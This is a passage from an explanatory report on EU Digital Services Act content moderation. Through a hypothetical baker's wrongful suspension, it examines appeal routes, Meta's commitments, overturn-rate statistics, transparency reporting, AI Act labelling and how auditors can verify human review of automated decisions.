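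There is also a technical reason to involve a person at this stage. Vargas Penagos describes "distribution shift", the drop in an automated tool's performance when content differs significantly from its training data. If the classifier learned about drug sales mainly from English advertisements, a Polish cake list is the kind of post it will get wrong. Running the same classifier again would repeat the mistake.

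Cost is a weaker objection to human review of appeals than to human review of moderation as a whole. Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* cites Commission figures from February 2026 showing that users had contested 165 million decisions through platforms' own systems and that platforms had reversed about 30% of them. Spread evenly over two years, that is about 226,000 complaints a day. At 90 seconds each, 942 reviewers on duty could read them all, and at five minutes each it would take about 3,140. Platforms would need more reviewers to handle peaks and the number of languages, but these totals cover all the platforms together.

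Ewa may also need help before she can complain, for example if the suspension locks her out of the complaint form. Article 12 requires every online intermediary to offer a contact point where users can choose a means of communication that does not rely solely on automated tools, so a support chatbot that never lets Ewa reach an employee would not be enough. The recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III* adds that companies should make all reasonable efforts to provide enough staff for this contact point.

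### The case against Facebook and Instagram

Meta's complaint system shows how a right to appeal can exist without being much use. The European Commission opened proceedings in April 2024. In October 2025, its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) announced the preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram made it too hard to report illegal content and did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively.

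According to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, Meta's reporting process included unnecessary steps and "dark patterns" (designs that confuse or discourage users). Users who appealed apparently could not explain why they disagreed or provide evidence. Ireland's regulator had forwarded dozens of complaints. A senior Commission official told Agence Europe that people who don't finish such a process probably won't try again. Meta denied breaching the law and said it had already changed its reporting and appeal tools.

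The finding about appeals is hard to reconcile with the Oversight Board's account. The Board says that in late 2023 Meta began letting users add context to their appeals, and later extended this to all its content rules. In February 2024 more than 7 million people appealed against removals under the rules on hateful conduct, and 80% of them added context. One possible explanation is that users could choose from a few prepared reasons, such as satire or raising awareness, but could not write their own. That would help a comedian much more than Ewa, who needs to explain that poppy seeds are a cake filling.

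#### What Meta promised

On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made a set of commitments from Meta legally binding. Meta has four months, until the end of March 2027, to carry them out, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

Most of the changes concern reporting. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that users will reach the reporting tool within two clicks instead of 11 to 20. They will choose from common categories such as fraud instead of giving a legal explanation, and Meta will fill in the details it already has for signed-in users. Meta will also remove prompts that urged people to consult a lawyer before reporting illegal content.

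Meta will add a text box to its appeals and let users attach up to three files. Ewa could explain the misunderstanding and send a photo of the cake, the recipe and her business registration. This is an improvement because otherwise even a careful reviewer might have only the price list to judge.

But the commitments, as The Brussels Times lists them, add no human review and set no deadline for answering. Article 20 already requires qualified staff to supervise the decisions, and nothing in the list makes it easier to check that those staff read what users write. This matters more now that Meta is giving much of its reviewers' work to language models. The commitments also apply only to users in the EU.

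The Commission did not fine Meta or make a final finding that it had broken the law. Reports differ on when this part of the case ends. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission has already adopted two closing decisions, while TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* says the relevant proceedings will close after Meta has made the changes. The Commission will monitor compliance, and a company that breaks a binding commitment can be fined under the DSA. The Commission is still investigating deceptive advertisements, disinformation and the visibility of political content.

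The settlement should help users sooner than a fine that Meta might have fought in court for years. But there is still no ruling on what an effective appeal requires, and the Commission could have applied one to other platforms.

### Taking the case to an outside body

If the platform rejects Ewa's complaint, she can go to court or to an out-of-court dispute settlement body. National regulators certify these bodies under Article 21 of the DSA. Ewa can choose any certified body that handles her kind of dispute, and she doesn't have to complain to the platform first. She pays nothing or a nominal fee, and the platform pays the body's fees if she wins. A decision normally takes up to 90 days, or 180 in very complex cases, which is a long time for a baker who takes her orders through the account.

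The decision does not bind the platform, which only has to engage with the process in good faith. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes one of these bodies, which covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. During the reporting period, it accepted disputes about content that a platform had left up, and about accounts suspended and content removed within the previous six months.

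Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, according to Euronews (2026). Many never lead to a decision. In its first report, covering November 2024 to August 2025, the centre counted nearly 10,000 disputes, of which only about 3,300 were within its scope.

The centre reviewed 1,400 cases in which platforms had left up content reported as hate speech, and it disagreed with the platform in 70% of them. It told RTÉ that platforms had rejected many of the decisions against them or not responded, so much of the content stayed online. It also complained that platforms don't consistently tell it whether they have carried out its decisions.

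Meta's Oversight Board hears far fewer cases but has more power over them. Users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads anywhere in the world can appeal to it once they have used up Meta's own appeals, and the Board picks the cases it considers most important. Meta must follow the Board's decision on whether the content stays up. Meta can reject the Board's broader recommendations but must respond to them within 60 days. The Board reports that Meta has implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations.

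| Route | Who can use it | Is the platform bound? | Cases and reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform's own complaint system | Affected users and people who reported content, in the EU | Yes, the decision is its own | 165 million contested decisions by February 2026, about 30% reversed |
| Certified dispute bodies | The same people | No | Over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, 52% reversed |
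| Oversight Board | Meta's users worldwide, after Meta's own appeal | Yes on the content, no on recommendations | A small number that the Board selects |

Ewa's suspension would probably not interest the Board unless it illustrated a wider problem, such as classifiers that misclassify Polish food names. In that case, the Board's recommendation could help thousands of sellers. After the Board found a wrongly banned cartoon in one of Meta's image banks, it urged the company to reassess banked images when many users successfully appealed. Meta then introduced a way to detect a sudden rise in harmless posts that match a banked image, so that it can delete the image from the bank and stop removing new copies.

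A trust funds the Board, and Meta cannot take back money it has committed if it dislikes a decision. However, the Board says it is fully funded only up to 2027.

### Why overturn rates mislead

A high overturn rate does not necessarily show that a platform's AI is unreliable, because the rate can include cases decided by default. Appeals Centre Europe reported that more than three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so decisions went against the platform. Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* explains that this figure included cases in which the centre ruled for the user by default because the platform never sent the content.

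Suppose a body makes 100 decisions, 50 of them by default in the user's favour. If it also sides with the user in 28 of the other 50, it can report that it overturned 78% of the platform's decisions. But it disagreed with only 56% of those it could examine. The default rulings are evidence that the platform did not cooperate, but they are little help in judging its moderation.

The second problem is that few users appeal, and those who do are not typical. A seller who has lost her income is more likely to appeal than a teenager whose joke was removed, and someone who was selling drugs may not appeal because he knows he broke the rules. The next table compares two imaginary platforms that each suspend 10,000 accounts. It assumes that reviewers decide every appeal correctly.

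| | Platform A, with a clear appeal button | Platform B, with a hidden appeal form |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful suspensions | 500 (5%) | 2,000 (20%) |
| Wrongly suspended users who appeal | 200 (40% of them) | 100 (5% of them) |
| Rightly suspended users who appeal | 285 (3% of them) | 240 (3% of them) |
| Total appeals | 485 | 340 |
| Overturn rate | 41% | 29% |

Platform B makes four times as many mistakes but has the lower overturn rate, because it discourages the people most likely to win from appealing. Neither rate is close to the platform's actual error rate. Poor review of appeals distorts the rate further. If Platform A's reviewers corrected only 60% of the mistakes they saw and wrongly reversed 5% of the correct suspensions, its overturn rate would fall to 28% even though its AI had not changed.

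The 30% reversal rate that platforms reported under the DSA covers only contested decisions, so it isn't the error rate for all their decisions. The 52% figure from the dispute bodies covers an even narrower group, because these users had to find a body that most people have never heard of.

Users may also have an easier option than appealing. Since early 2025, Meta has let people who commit a first, less serious violation avoid a strike on their account by completing a short educational exercise. The Oversight Board reports that about 7.8 million Facebook and Instagram users viewed the notice in three months. Nearly 3 million started the exercise, and most of them finished it. The exercise is fairer than a strike for people who broke a rule by accident. But some users who completed it may have done nothing wrong and chosen it because it was less trouble than an appeal. The mistaken decisions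 against them would not appear in any overturn rate.

The number of reversals is more informative than the rate. If most of the reversals were right, the nearly 50 million decisions platforms reversed are a rough minimum for the number they got wrong. Comparing appeal success rates within one platform can also help. If appeals against drug-sale suspensions start succeeding twice as often in Polish as in German, someone should look at the Polish cases, whatever the overall rate is. To estimate its error rate, the platform still has to re-examine a random sample of decisions, including those nobody contested.

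### Explaining the ranking

Suppose Ewa gets her account back, but her posts now reach only half as many people. Article 17 entitles her to another statement of reasons if the platform has demoted the posts because it thinks they break a rule, but she gets no notice if the ranking program predicts that fewer people want to see cakes.

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. They must name the most important criteria and give the reasons for their relative importance. They must also describe any options users have to change the ranking and, if there are several, let users switch between them directly from the feed.

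Ewa might learn from such an explanation that the feed favours accounts people often interact with, so she could ask her customers to comment more. She can't learn from it why Tuesday's post did badly. She also can't easily tell a demotion from a loss of interest, because views fall in both cases. So when the platform quietly demotes a user's posts, she may not realise that it owed her a notice. The platform could solve this at little cost by adding a page to her account settings that lists every current restriction or confirms that there are none.

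### Labels on chatbots and synthetic media

Users should also know when they are dealing with AI. Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. If an assistant called "Kasia" answers Ewa's questions about her suspension, it has to identify itself as AI by the start of the conversation.

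The law requires generated images, audio, video and text to carry a mark that software can read, which can be invisible to users. A separate rule requires organisations that publish deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) to disclose that the material is artificial. This rule does not cover purely personal use of AI, so someone who shares a fake video of a neighbour for fun has no duty under Article 50 to label it. Whether other users see a label then depends largely on whether the platform detects the mark and displays one.

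Meta already labels some AI content. According to the Oversight Board, in a 29-day period in October 2024, Facebook users saw over 360 million AI-labelled items and Instagram users saw 330 million. They clicked on the label for about 2% of these items on Facebook and 4% on Instagram. A label can still work if nobody clicks on it, because users may only need to see it. But platforms should show important information, such as which part of a video is fake, without requiring a click.

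#### The exemption for text that people have reviewed

Organisations must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. *Human oversight the real safeguard as AI content rules come into effect* (Gibson, 2026) describes the required review as "substantive". The legal article refers only to a process of human review or editorial control, so publishers may disagree about how thorough it has to be.

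Suppose a platform uses AI to write summaries of election debates for its news page. One editor approves 200 summaries in an hour. Another approves 12, checks them against recordings of the debates and corrects a quotation that the AI gave to the wrong candidate. If the platform claims the labelling exemption for both editors' summaries, readers see no labels and can't tell which summaries were checked against the recordings.

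Watermarks can't show whether a person wrote most of the final version of a text or checked any of it. Gibson notes that Anthropic's invisible watermark for text from its Claude models stays with the text when someone copies or edits it. The watermark shows only that Claude was involved at some point.

The publisher's own records would be better evidence. The publisher could keep each AI draft with the published version and record who edited it, how long they spent and which sources they checked. An unchanged draft, like a low override rate, proves little by itself, but if an editor approves 2,000 drafts in a row without changing any, the publisher should find out why.

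For a stronger test, the publisher could put a false figure or an invented quotation into 50 drafts and count how many the editor catches, with a safeguard to keep any missed errors from going online. If the editor misses 40, the publisher should label its summaries as AI-generated until the review improves.

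## What platforms publish about automation and human review

A user learns about one decision from a notice or label. To find out how often a platform's software acts alone, or how many of its moderators read Polish, people have to use two public records created by the DSA. Transparency reports give totals for a period, and the Transparency Database has a separate entry for each restriction a platform reports. Platforms supply the figures for both records, but the figures often differ.

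### Transparency reports

Online intermediaries must report on their moderation at least once a year, and the largest services every six months. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, the reports should cover how much content a service removed and how often its automated moderation makes mistakes. The largest services must also describe their moderators' qualifications and language skills.

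Transparency reports used to be hard to compare because platforms chose their own formats. The template in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) now has fixed sections for automated moderation, indicators of its accuracy, and staff. Software can read the completed reports; for example, Snap's *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026), the Danish page for Snapchat's report, offers eleven data files.

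The first reports in this format covered the second half of 2025 and were due by the end of February 2026. ChatGPT's first report is due a year later, six months after its designation. As a search engine, ChatGPT does not have to send entries to the database, because that duty applies only to online platforms.

#### What TikTok's figures reveal

TikTok removed about 104 million items in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. People therefore took some part in about 6.1 million removals, or 34,000 a day. TikTok reported 3,738 moderators, so that is about nine a day for each moderator, compared with 240 cases in the earlier staffing example.

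TikTok's moderators probably also do work that the number of removals doesn't count. They may review posts that they decide to leave up, answer complaints and check samples of the software's work, but a reader can't tell how they divide their time.

| Published figure | What a reader can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 94.1% of removals had no human review | Software acted alone about 98 million times | How often it was wrong for each rule |
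| The other 5.9% | A person took some part in about 6.1 million removals | How long they spent, what they saw and how often they disagreed with the software |
| 3,738 moderators | The number has fallen by 41% since October 2024 | Whether those who remain have more or less time for each case |

An overall percentage can also hide large differences between rules. Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025) compared Instagram's first four DSA reports in *From Reports to Reality*. In the fourth report, software made 86% of all removals, including 99.8% of those for spam but only 17% of those for restricted goods and services, the category that would include Ewa's supposed drug sale. Excluding spam, software made 73% of removals.

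The totals can be hard to interpret. In Instagram's first report, the listed categories accounted for about 5 million of 76 million removals. The rest appeared only in a total that included "other violations". This gap had almost disappeared by the fourth report.

#### Moderators by language

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports in the common format from eight social networks. The reports count moderators by language, which shows how many could read a post in each language but not how many did. A moderator who speaks Polish, German and English can appear in all three rows, so adding up the rows overstates the number of moderators.

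Meta reported that all its moderators were proficient in English, although only 4% worked exclusively in it. Facebook and Instagram share moderators, so adding their figures counts the same people twice. Some moderators who work in Spanish or Portuguese also handle content from outside the EU. YouTube listed 6,024 moderators without specifying their language or explaining what they did. X reported slightly more English speakers than its total number of moderators.

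Even if the figure were correct, Ewa could not tell from it whether a Polish speaker reads Polish complaints. A platform could employ 100 Polish speakers and have most of them review English posts.

### The Transparency Database

Since September 2023, the European Commission has published the statements of reasons that platforms send it, without personal data, in a public database. The database listed more than 4.7 billion statements on 16 November 2026, according to *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026). One field records whether the platform detected the content by automated means. Another records whether the decision was not, partially or fully automated. If a classifier both flagged Ewa's price list and suspended her account, the correct values would be "yes" and "fully".

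Brandes examined 25 real entries from 25 platforms. In one, the platform explained that the team that made the decision did not know the content's date, so it had copied the decision's date to upload the entry. A team was probably involved, but the entry does not show how many people looked at the item, whether they understood its language or how long they took.

The copied date is also misleading. Researchers often measure how quickly a platform acts by subtracting the content's date from the decision's date, so this entry would count as same-day moderation even if the item had been online for years.

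Another platform had written "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts behind the decision. In 18 of the 25 entries, no free text explained why the item broke the rule. The sample is tiny, almost all of it comes from one day, and a language model did the initial coding, which Brandes then checked. Still, the examples show that a complete entry can contain almost no information.

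### What studies of the database have found

The earliest studies are now useful mainly as a baseline. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) analysed 131 million entries from ten days in November 2023, including those from shops and app stores. X, LinkedIn and Booking.com reported no automated decisions, while TikTok and Google Shopping described most or all of theirs as fully automated.

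*The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2025) examines 353 million entries that eight social networks submitted to the database in its first 100 days, and compares them with the platforms' own reports. TikTok's report attributed 45% of its removals of non-advertising content to software, while its database entries attributed 95%. The report and the entries cover periods that only partly overlap, but a change in moderation is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

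The common template was supposed to make such comparisons easier. The European Commission's announcement of the first reports, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), notes that the reports and the database now use the same categories. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci tested this with all 630 million entries from the same eight networks for the second half of 2025. The table gives two totals, which should match, for the restrictions that each network imposed on its own initiative for violations of its terms.

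| Platform | How its entries describe decisions | Actions in the database | Actions in its report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | None fully automated | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | None fully automated | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Pinterest | 99% partially automated | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 91% fully automated | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 28% fully automated in late 2023, advertisements included | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
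| Snapchat | 74% without any automation in late 2023 | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 64% detected by software but decided by people in late 2023 | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| X | Almost none automated | None | 20.9 million |

For Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest, the number of actions in the database is fairly close to the number in the reports. For YouTube, Snapchat and LinkedIn, the database contains fewer than one in 20 of the reported actions, so a researcher who used only the database would conclude that these platforms hardly moderate on their own initiative.

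The two records also differ on automation. Pinterest, YouTube and LinkedIn all declared much more automated moderation in their reports than in the database. X's database entries describe decisions that people made without software on the same day a post appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. They gave these entries the lowest possible score but rated X's report among the best, and they suspect that separate teams produce the two.

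Platforms also interpret ordinary fields differently. Pinterest gave "other" as the content type in every entry, usually adding that the item was a "Pin", which can be a picture or a video. X described nearly all its items as synthetic media. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) found that the database's categories overlap and often fit platforms' own rules poorly, so someone filling in an entry may have several reasonable choices. Vague entries are therefore not always attempts to hide something.

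### What "partially automated" can mean

A platform might record three removals as partially automated even though they involve different amounts of human review. In each case, a classifier flags the post. For the first, a moderator reads the conversation, looks up a slang word and confirms the removal after five minutes. For the second, a moderator clicks "confirm" after two seconds. The software removes the third by itself, and an employee later checks a sample of similar removals.

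Meta may use the label for cases like the third. In its reports for mid-2023, it attributed 94% of removals on Facebook and 98% on Instagram to automation, but none of its database entries described a decision as fully automated. Trujillo and colleagues suggest that Meta may have used the label because people check the software's accuracy. They disagree with this use because no person takes part in the removal itself. Meta's entries for the second half of 2025 still described no decisions as fully automated.

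In its entries, Pinterest usually says that people detected the content and that the decision was partially automated, but in its report it describes most of the same work as solely automated. A person may judge an image once, and software may then remove every copy. This would fit the age of the posts, half of which had been online for more than a year when Pinterest acted. If so, both descriptions are defensible, but nobody looked at most of the individual posts.

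The ambiguity favours platforms, because "partially automated" suggests human review without committing the company to any particular amount of it. Clearer values would describe what the person did:

- No person took part in the decision.
- Software applied an earlier human decision to a copy.
- A person reviewed the decision after it took effect.
- A person decided before it took effect.

These values would separate the first two posts in the example from the third, but they would still not distinguish five minutes from two seconds.

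### Why an error rate needs its method

The reports give three measures of automated moderation. Accuracy is the share of all the software's decisions that are right, including decisions to leave posts alone. Precision is the share of its removals that are right, and recall is the share of actual violations that it catches. These are some of the platforms' own figures for the second half of 2025, as Trujillo and colleagues list them:

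| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

YouTube's figures show that software can have a high accuracy rate without finding much of the content that breaks the rules. If all three figures describe the same 100,000 items, about 1,080 items broke the rules and the software caught one or two. A program that removed nothing would have been equally accurate, because almost all the items followed the rules. The very low recall may come from an unusual way of counting rather than a system that misses nearly everything, but readers can't tell which from the figures.

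Figures from one company can also appear to conflict. Meta's integrity report for the third quarter of 2025 put correct removals on Instagram at more than 87%, while the DSA report for the second half of the year gives a precision of 97%. Both figures could be right if they cover different countries or kinds of decision. Euronews reported in October 2024 that TikTok claimed 99.1% accuracy for its automated moderation of videos and advertisements. The later figure of 91.8% may reflect a change in what TikTok measured rather than a decline in the software's accuracy.

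An average also hides which languages the software handles badly. The DSA requires the largest services to report accuracy for each official EU language. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24, and X covered seven. Pinterest gave no breakdown by language or country. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported accuracy by country instead, which is a poor substitute in Belgium, where a good result in French could hide a bad one in Dutch.

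Auditors may miss the same errors as the software they check. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) points out that a platform's auditors use the same rulebook and tools as the system they measure. If the rulebook wrongly treats poppy seeds as drugs, an auditor will mark Ewa's suspension as correct. The paper, written by Meta employees, adds that the DSA requires platforms to disclose their method but does not define accuracy or make them set a target in advance.

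One proposal is a simple check based on appeals. Suppose a platform promises that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong, then removes a million posts and later reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal. At least 4.7% of the removals were wrong by its own standard, so it missed the target. This holds even though people who appeal are unrepresentative, because errors that nobody appealed could only raise the total. The conclusion would fail only if more than about 36% of the reversals did not correct real errors.

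This check can show that an error rate is too high but not that it is acceptable, since there may be few reversals only because few users appealed. The platform must also match each reversal to the original batch of removals and exclude reversals based on new evidence. If Ewa won only because she sent a photo of the cake, her case would not count. Agarwal and colleagues have not tested the method on real data. It would still be useful to outsiders if platforms published a target beforehand and counted reversals this way.

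### Fields that would show more

Defining the automation field more clearly would be the easiest improvement. Trujillo and colleagues also recommend making more database fields mandatory and having software check reports before publication. Such a check would have caught X's surplus of English speakers. Verfassungsblog (2025) argues for softer guidelines on methods and periods instead of a template that everyone follows blindly. Guidelines might suit written risk assessments, but they would not ensure that platforms use "partially automated" in the same way.

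To judge human review itself, readers would need information that neither record now requires:

| Addition | Where it belongs | What it would show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time a person spent on the case, in broad bands | Database entry | Whether review could have been more than a click | An open screen counts as time even if nobody is reading |
| Whether the reviewer reads the post's language | Database entry | Whether Polish speakers judge Polish posts | A fluent reader may not know local slang |
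| Share of AI decisions that reviewers override, by type of rule | Transparency report | Where people and software disagree | It mixes useful corrections with new mistakes |
| Results on seeded errors, by type of rule and language | Transparency report | How many of the AI's mistakes reviewers catch | Easy test cases make reviewers look better |

The last addition would be the most valuable, provided platforms also published how often reviewers wrongly reverse correct decisions. With a sound error rate for the software as well, readers could do the earlier break-even calculation themselves. The time bands would have a narrower use, which is to help readers judge how carefully cases were reviewed. If a platform spent less than five seconds each on 80% of the cases it called partially automated, few people would accept that it had reviewed them carefully.

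### Objections to publishing more

Platforms can reasonably object that abusers would study the figures. If a table showed that reviewers catch 90% of missed drug advertisements in German but only 40% in Danish, dealers would know which language to use. The DSA already exempts spam from statements of reasons for a similar reason. A platform could publish results for broad groups of rules after a delay and give the detailed table only to regulators. The objection is much weaker for ranges of review time, because knowing that a typical review takes 40 seconds would hardly help dealers avoid detection.

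Staff privacy is harder to protect in languages with few reviewers. If only two people review Maltese posts, publishing the Maltese test results is almost the same as publishing their performance reviews. The platform could combine the results for languages with fewer than ten reviewers, but then the public couldn't see separate results for the languages where oversight may be weakest. Recording the time per case could also put more pressure on moderators to hurry, unless the platform keeps the data out of individual evaluations.

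The cost of the new fields depends on what a platform already records. Moderation software can log when a reviewer opens and closes a case, and this field would be needed only for decisions involving a person, which made up about 6 million of TikTok's 104 million removals. Language is harder to report. Snapchat, for example, explained in its report that it does not generally track the language of content. Seeded errors take up reviewers' time, but they added only 1% to the work in the earlier example. Limiting the new fields to the largest services would spare small companies the expense.

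Platforms could also manipulate the new figures. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues adjusting or falsifying records. In one account, staff changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards. A manager who wants better time bands could tell moderators to leave each case open for a minute. Brandes therefore recommends comparing such records with ones the decision-makers did not write.

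## Checking from outside that the oversight happens

Platforms write the records of their own human review, and some practitioners have described colleagues changing such records just before an audit. An outsider therefore has to test whether the review takes place and whether it does any good. The outsider's conclusions depend mostly on what the platform lets them see.

### Rules, mechanisms and evidence

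Companies use the word "control" for three different things, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq. Suppose a marketplace tells an auditor that a person reviews every permanent suspension of a seller. The stated control is the written policy requiring this review. The operating control is what puts that policy into practice, such as software that keeps an account open until a trained employee has read the case and chosen an outcome. The evidence of operation is a record that this happened, in one case or over a period.

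The marketplace's policy lacks a mechanism to enforce it if the software also has a button that confirms 200 suspensions at once. Even if the mechanism exists, managers may switch it off during the Christmas rush. A demonstration in March shows an auditor only that the software works in March. To establish what auditors call operating effectiveness, she also needs records from the rest of the year, especially the busiest weeks.

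A control can operate every day and still achieve nothing. Uber said that two employees had to agree before it dismissed a driver, but the court found the review little more than symbolic. Auditors of human review therefore also have to check how many of the AI's mistakes the reviewers catch.

Checklists can leave out whether oversight actually happens. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) lists ways to verify what the law requires. It labels each one a control, meaning a safeguard or process that should exist, or a test, meaning a measurement of how the system behaves. All seven entries for human oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over at any time or that tamper-evident logs record the system's actions. For robustness, the list includes stress tests and simulated attacks. An assessor who followed the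 list would know that a moderator can reverse a suspension, but not whether moderators reverse the mistaken ones.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

An outsider may see nine kinds of evidence about the marketplace's reviews:

| Evidence | What it can prove | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Written policies | The platform made a promise that others can hold it to | Staff may work differently |
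| Staff numbers | Whether there are enough people for the claimed reviews | The same people may have other work |
| Review logs | Someone opened the case and chose an outcome | A careless click leaves the same entry as careful study |
| Time per case | Some reviews were too short to be careful | The reviewer may have left the case open over lunch |
| Override records | Reviewers are able to reverse the AI | Useful and harmful reversals count alike |
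| Seeded tests | The share of known errors that reviewers catch | Test cases may be easier than real ones |
| Interviews | What staff believe they are allowed to do | Managers may choose or coach the people |
| Whistleblowers | Facts the platform would not volunteer | One person sees only part of the company |
| Test accounts | What happens to a user | They rarely show who or what made the decision |

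Staff numbers and review times can disprove a claim more easily than they can prove it. If the marketplace says that people review 100,000 cases a day for five minutes each, it needs 1,389 reviewers on duty. The claim is false if the marketplace has only 300. Having 2,000 would not prove the claim, because they might spend most of the day answering customers' emails. *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission* explains that the DSA does not prescribe resources for moderation, so the number of reviewers alone cannot show a breach of that law.

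Interviews work best with specific questions. A reviewer asked "Do you have the authority to overrule the software?" is likely to say yes. She will give a much more useful answer if asked to describe the last suspension she reversed and what her team leader said about it. The auditor should choose whom to interview and keep managers out of the room.

Whistleblowers can reveal what an auditor would not have known to ask about. In 2021 Frances Haugen released internal documents showing that Facebook's recommender system promoted inflammatory posts more strongly (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond the Checkbox*). But regular oversight can't depend on employees risking their careers, and leaked documents may describe a system that engineers have since replaced.

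Test accounts show how a platform treats a user whose behaviour the tester controls. In one experiment that Solarova and colleagues cite, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only that each video came with an explanation would have missed the false ones.

Real complaints can serve a similar purpose. For *Rights without reach* (2025), the German organisation HateAid reported illegal content to very large platforms between April 2024 and July 2025, then pursued internal complaints and dispute settlement. It found serious deficiencies in how platforms applied the new rules. The cases show where an ordinary user gets stuck, but they can't give a failure rate because they are not a random sample of all complaints.

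A tester could also send complaints in pairs. Suppose a platform wrongly suspends two similar accounts over posts about poppy-seed cakes. One owner explains the filling and attaches the recipe, while the other writes only "please reconsider". If both kinds of complaint succeed equally often over many pairs, the explanations made no difference. If the explained complaints succeed more often, the explanations were taken into account, but the reviewer may have been a language model rather than a person. The tester would need the platform's internal records to find out which.

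### How much a sample can show

Suppose an auditor draws 300 of last year's suspensions at random and finds an entry by a human reviewer in every one. The auditor can then be 95% confident, by the same calculation as for the photo editor's test requests, that fewer than about 1% of suspensions lack an entry. If the marketplace suspended 50,000 sellers, up to 500 of them may still have had no review. One missing entry in the sample would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%.

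The result does not show that anyone thought about the cases, because all 300 entries could have come from the button that confirms 200 suspensions at once. A sample of 3,000 would lower the upper limit to about 0.1%, but it would still only show that someone clicked to confirm.

The calculation also applies only to the list from which the auditor drew the sample. If the software leaves no log entry when it suspends someone by itself, those cases can't appear in the sample. The auditor should therefore compare the log with a record kept for another purpose, such as the suspension notices sent to sellers. If there are 50,000 notices but only 46,000 log entries, 8% of the suspensions are missing from the log.

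Seeded errors measure something closer to what users need. If reviewers catch 120 of 200 seeded errors, the estimated detection rate is 60%. The 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200), or about 7 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 53% and 67%. This would refute a claim that reviewers catch 80% of errors but not a claim that they catch 65%. Halving the margin would take 800 seeded errors.

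Results for small groups are much less certain. If 20 of the 200 errors were in Polish and reviewers caught 12, the detection rate would again be 60%, but the margin of error would be about 21 points. An auditor who wants to know how Polish sellers fare has to plan to include more Polish cases.

The same reviewers could pass the log test perfectly but miss 40% of the seeded errors. If a platform published only its log test results, the report would be accurate but would omit the worse result.

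### The yearly audit under the DSA

The DSA requires the largest services to have an independent audit at least once a year. Each company chooses its auditor and, as Google (2025) notes in its response to its auditors, pays for the audit. Zornetta (2026) describes some safeguards in *Beyond Self-Reporting*. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months, and it may not audit the platform for more than ten consecutive years or accept a fee that depends on the result. The large accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, which the platforms published in late 2024.

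Auditors must give "reasonable assurance", which means they must be confident enough to state that the information they checked is materially correct. Under the weaker standard of "limited assurance", they would say only that they had found no evidence of a material error. But Zornetta points out that the rules do not define a material error in a transparency report. Two careful auditors could therefore disagree about whether a missing error rate matters.

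Platforms also help set the standard auditors judge them by. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY's contract with Meta ruled out opinions on how to interpret the law. EY's criteria for Facebook repeated the text of the DSA and added Meta's own definitions where Meta had any. For example, the law requires platforms to handle complaints in a timely way, which Facebook defined as within 72 hours. That may be reasonable, but it might be too slow for a baker who takes orders through her account, and EY did not say whether it was good enough.

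For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If there is too little evidence, the auditor can decline to give an opinion, which is called a disclaimer.

The overall audit results give little information, though they look alarming. KPMG counts negative results for 18 of the 19 services in the first year, including "qualified" opinions, in which an auditor objects only to part of what it examined. Only Wikipedia's result was positive. Google Maps got a negative overall result even though it met 70 of its 74 applicable duties and partly met the other four. The useful information about human review is in the opinions on the separate duties.

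### What auditors found about human review and automation

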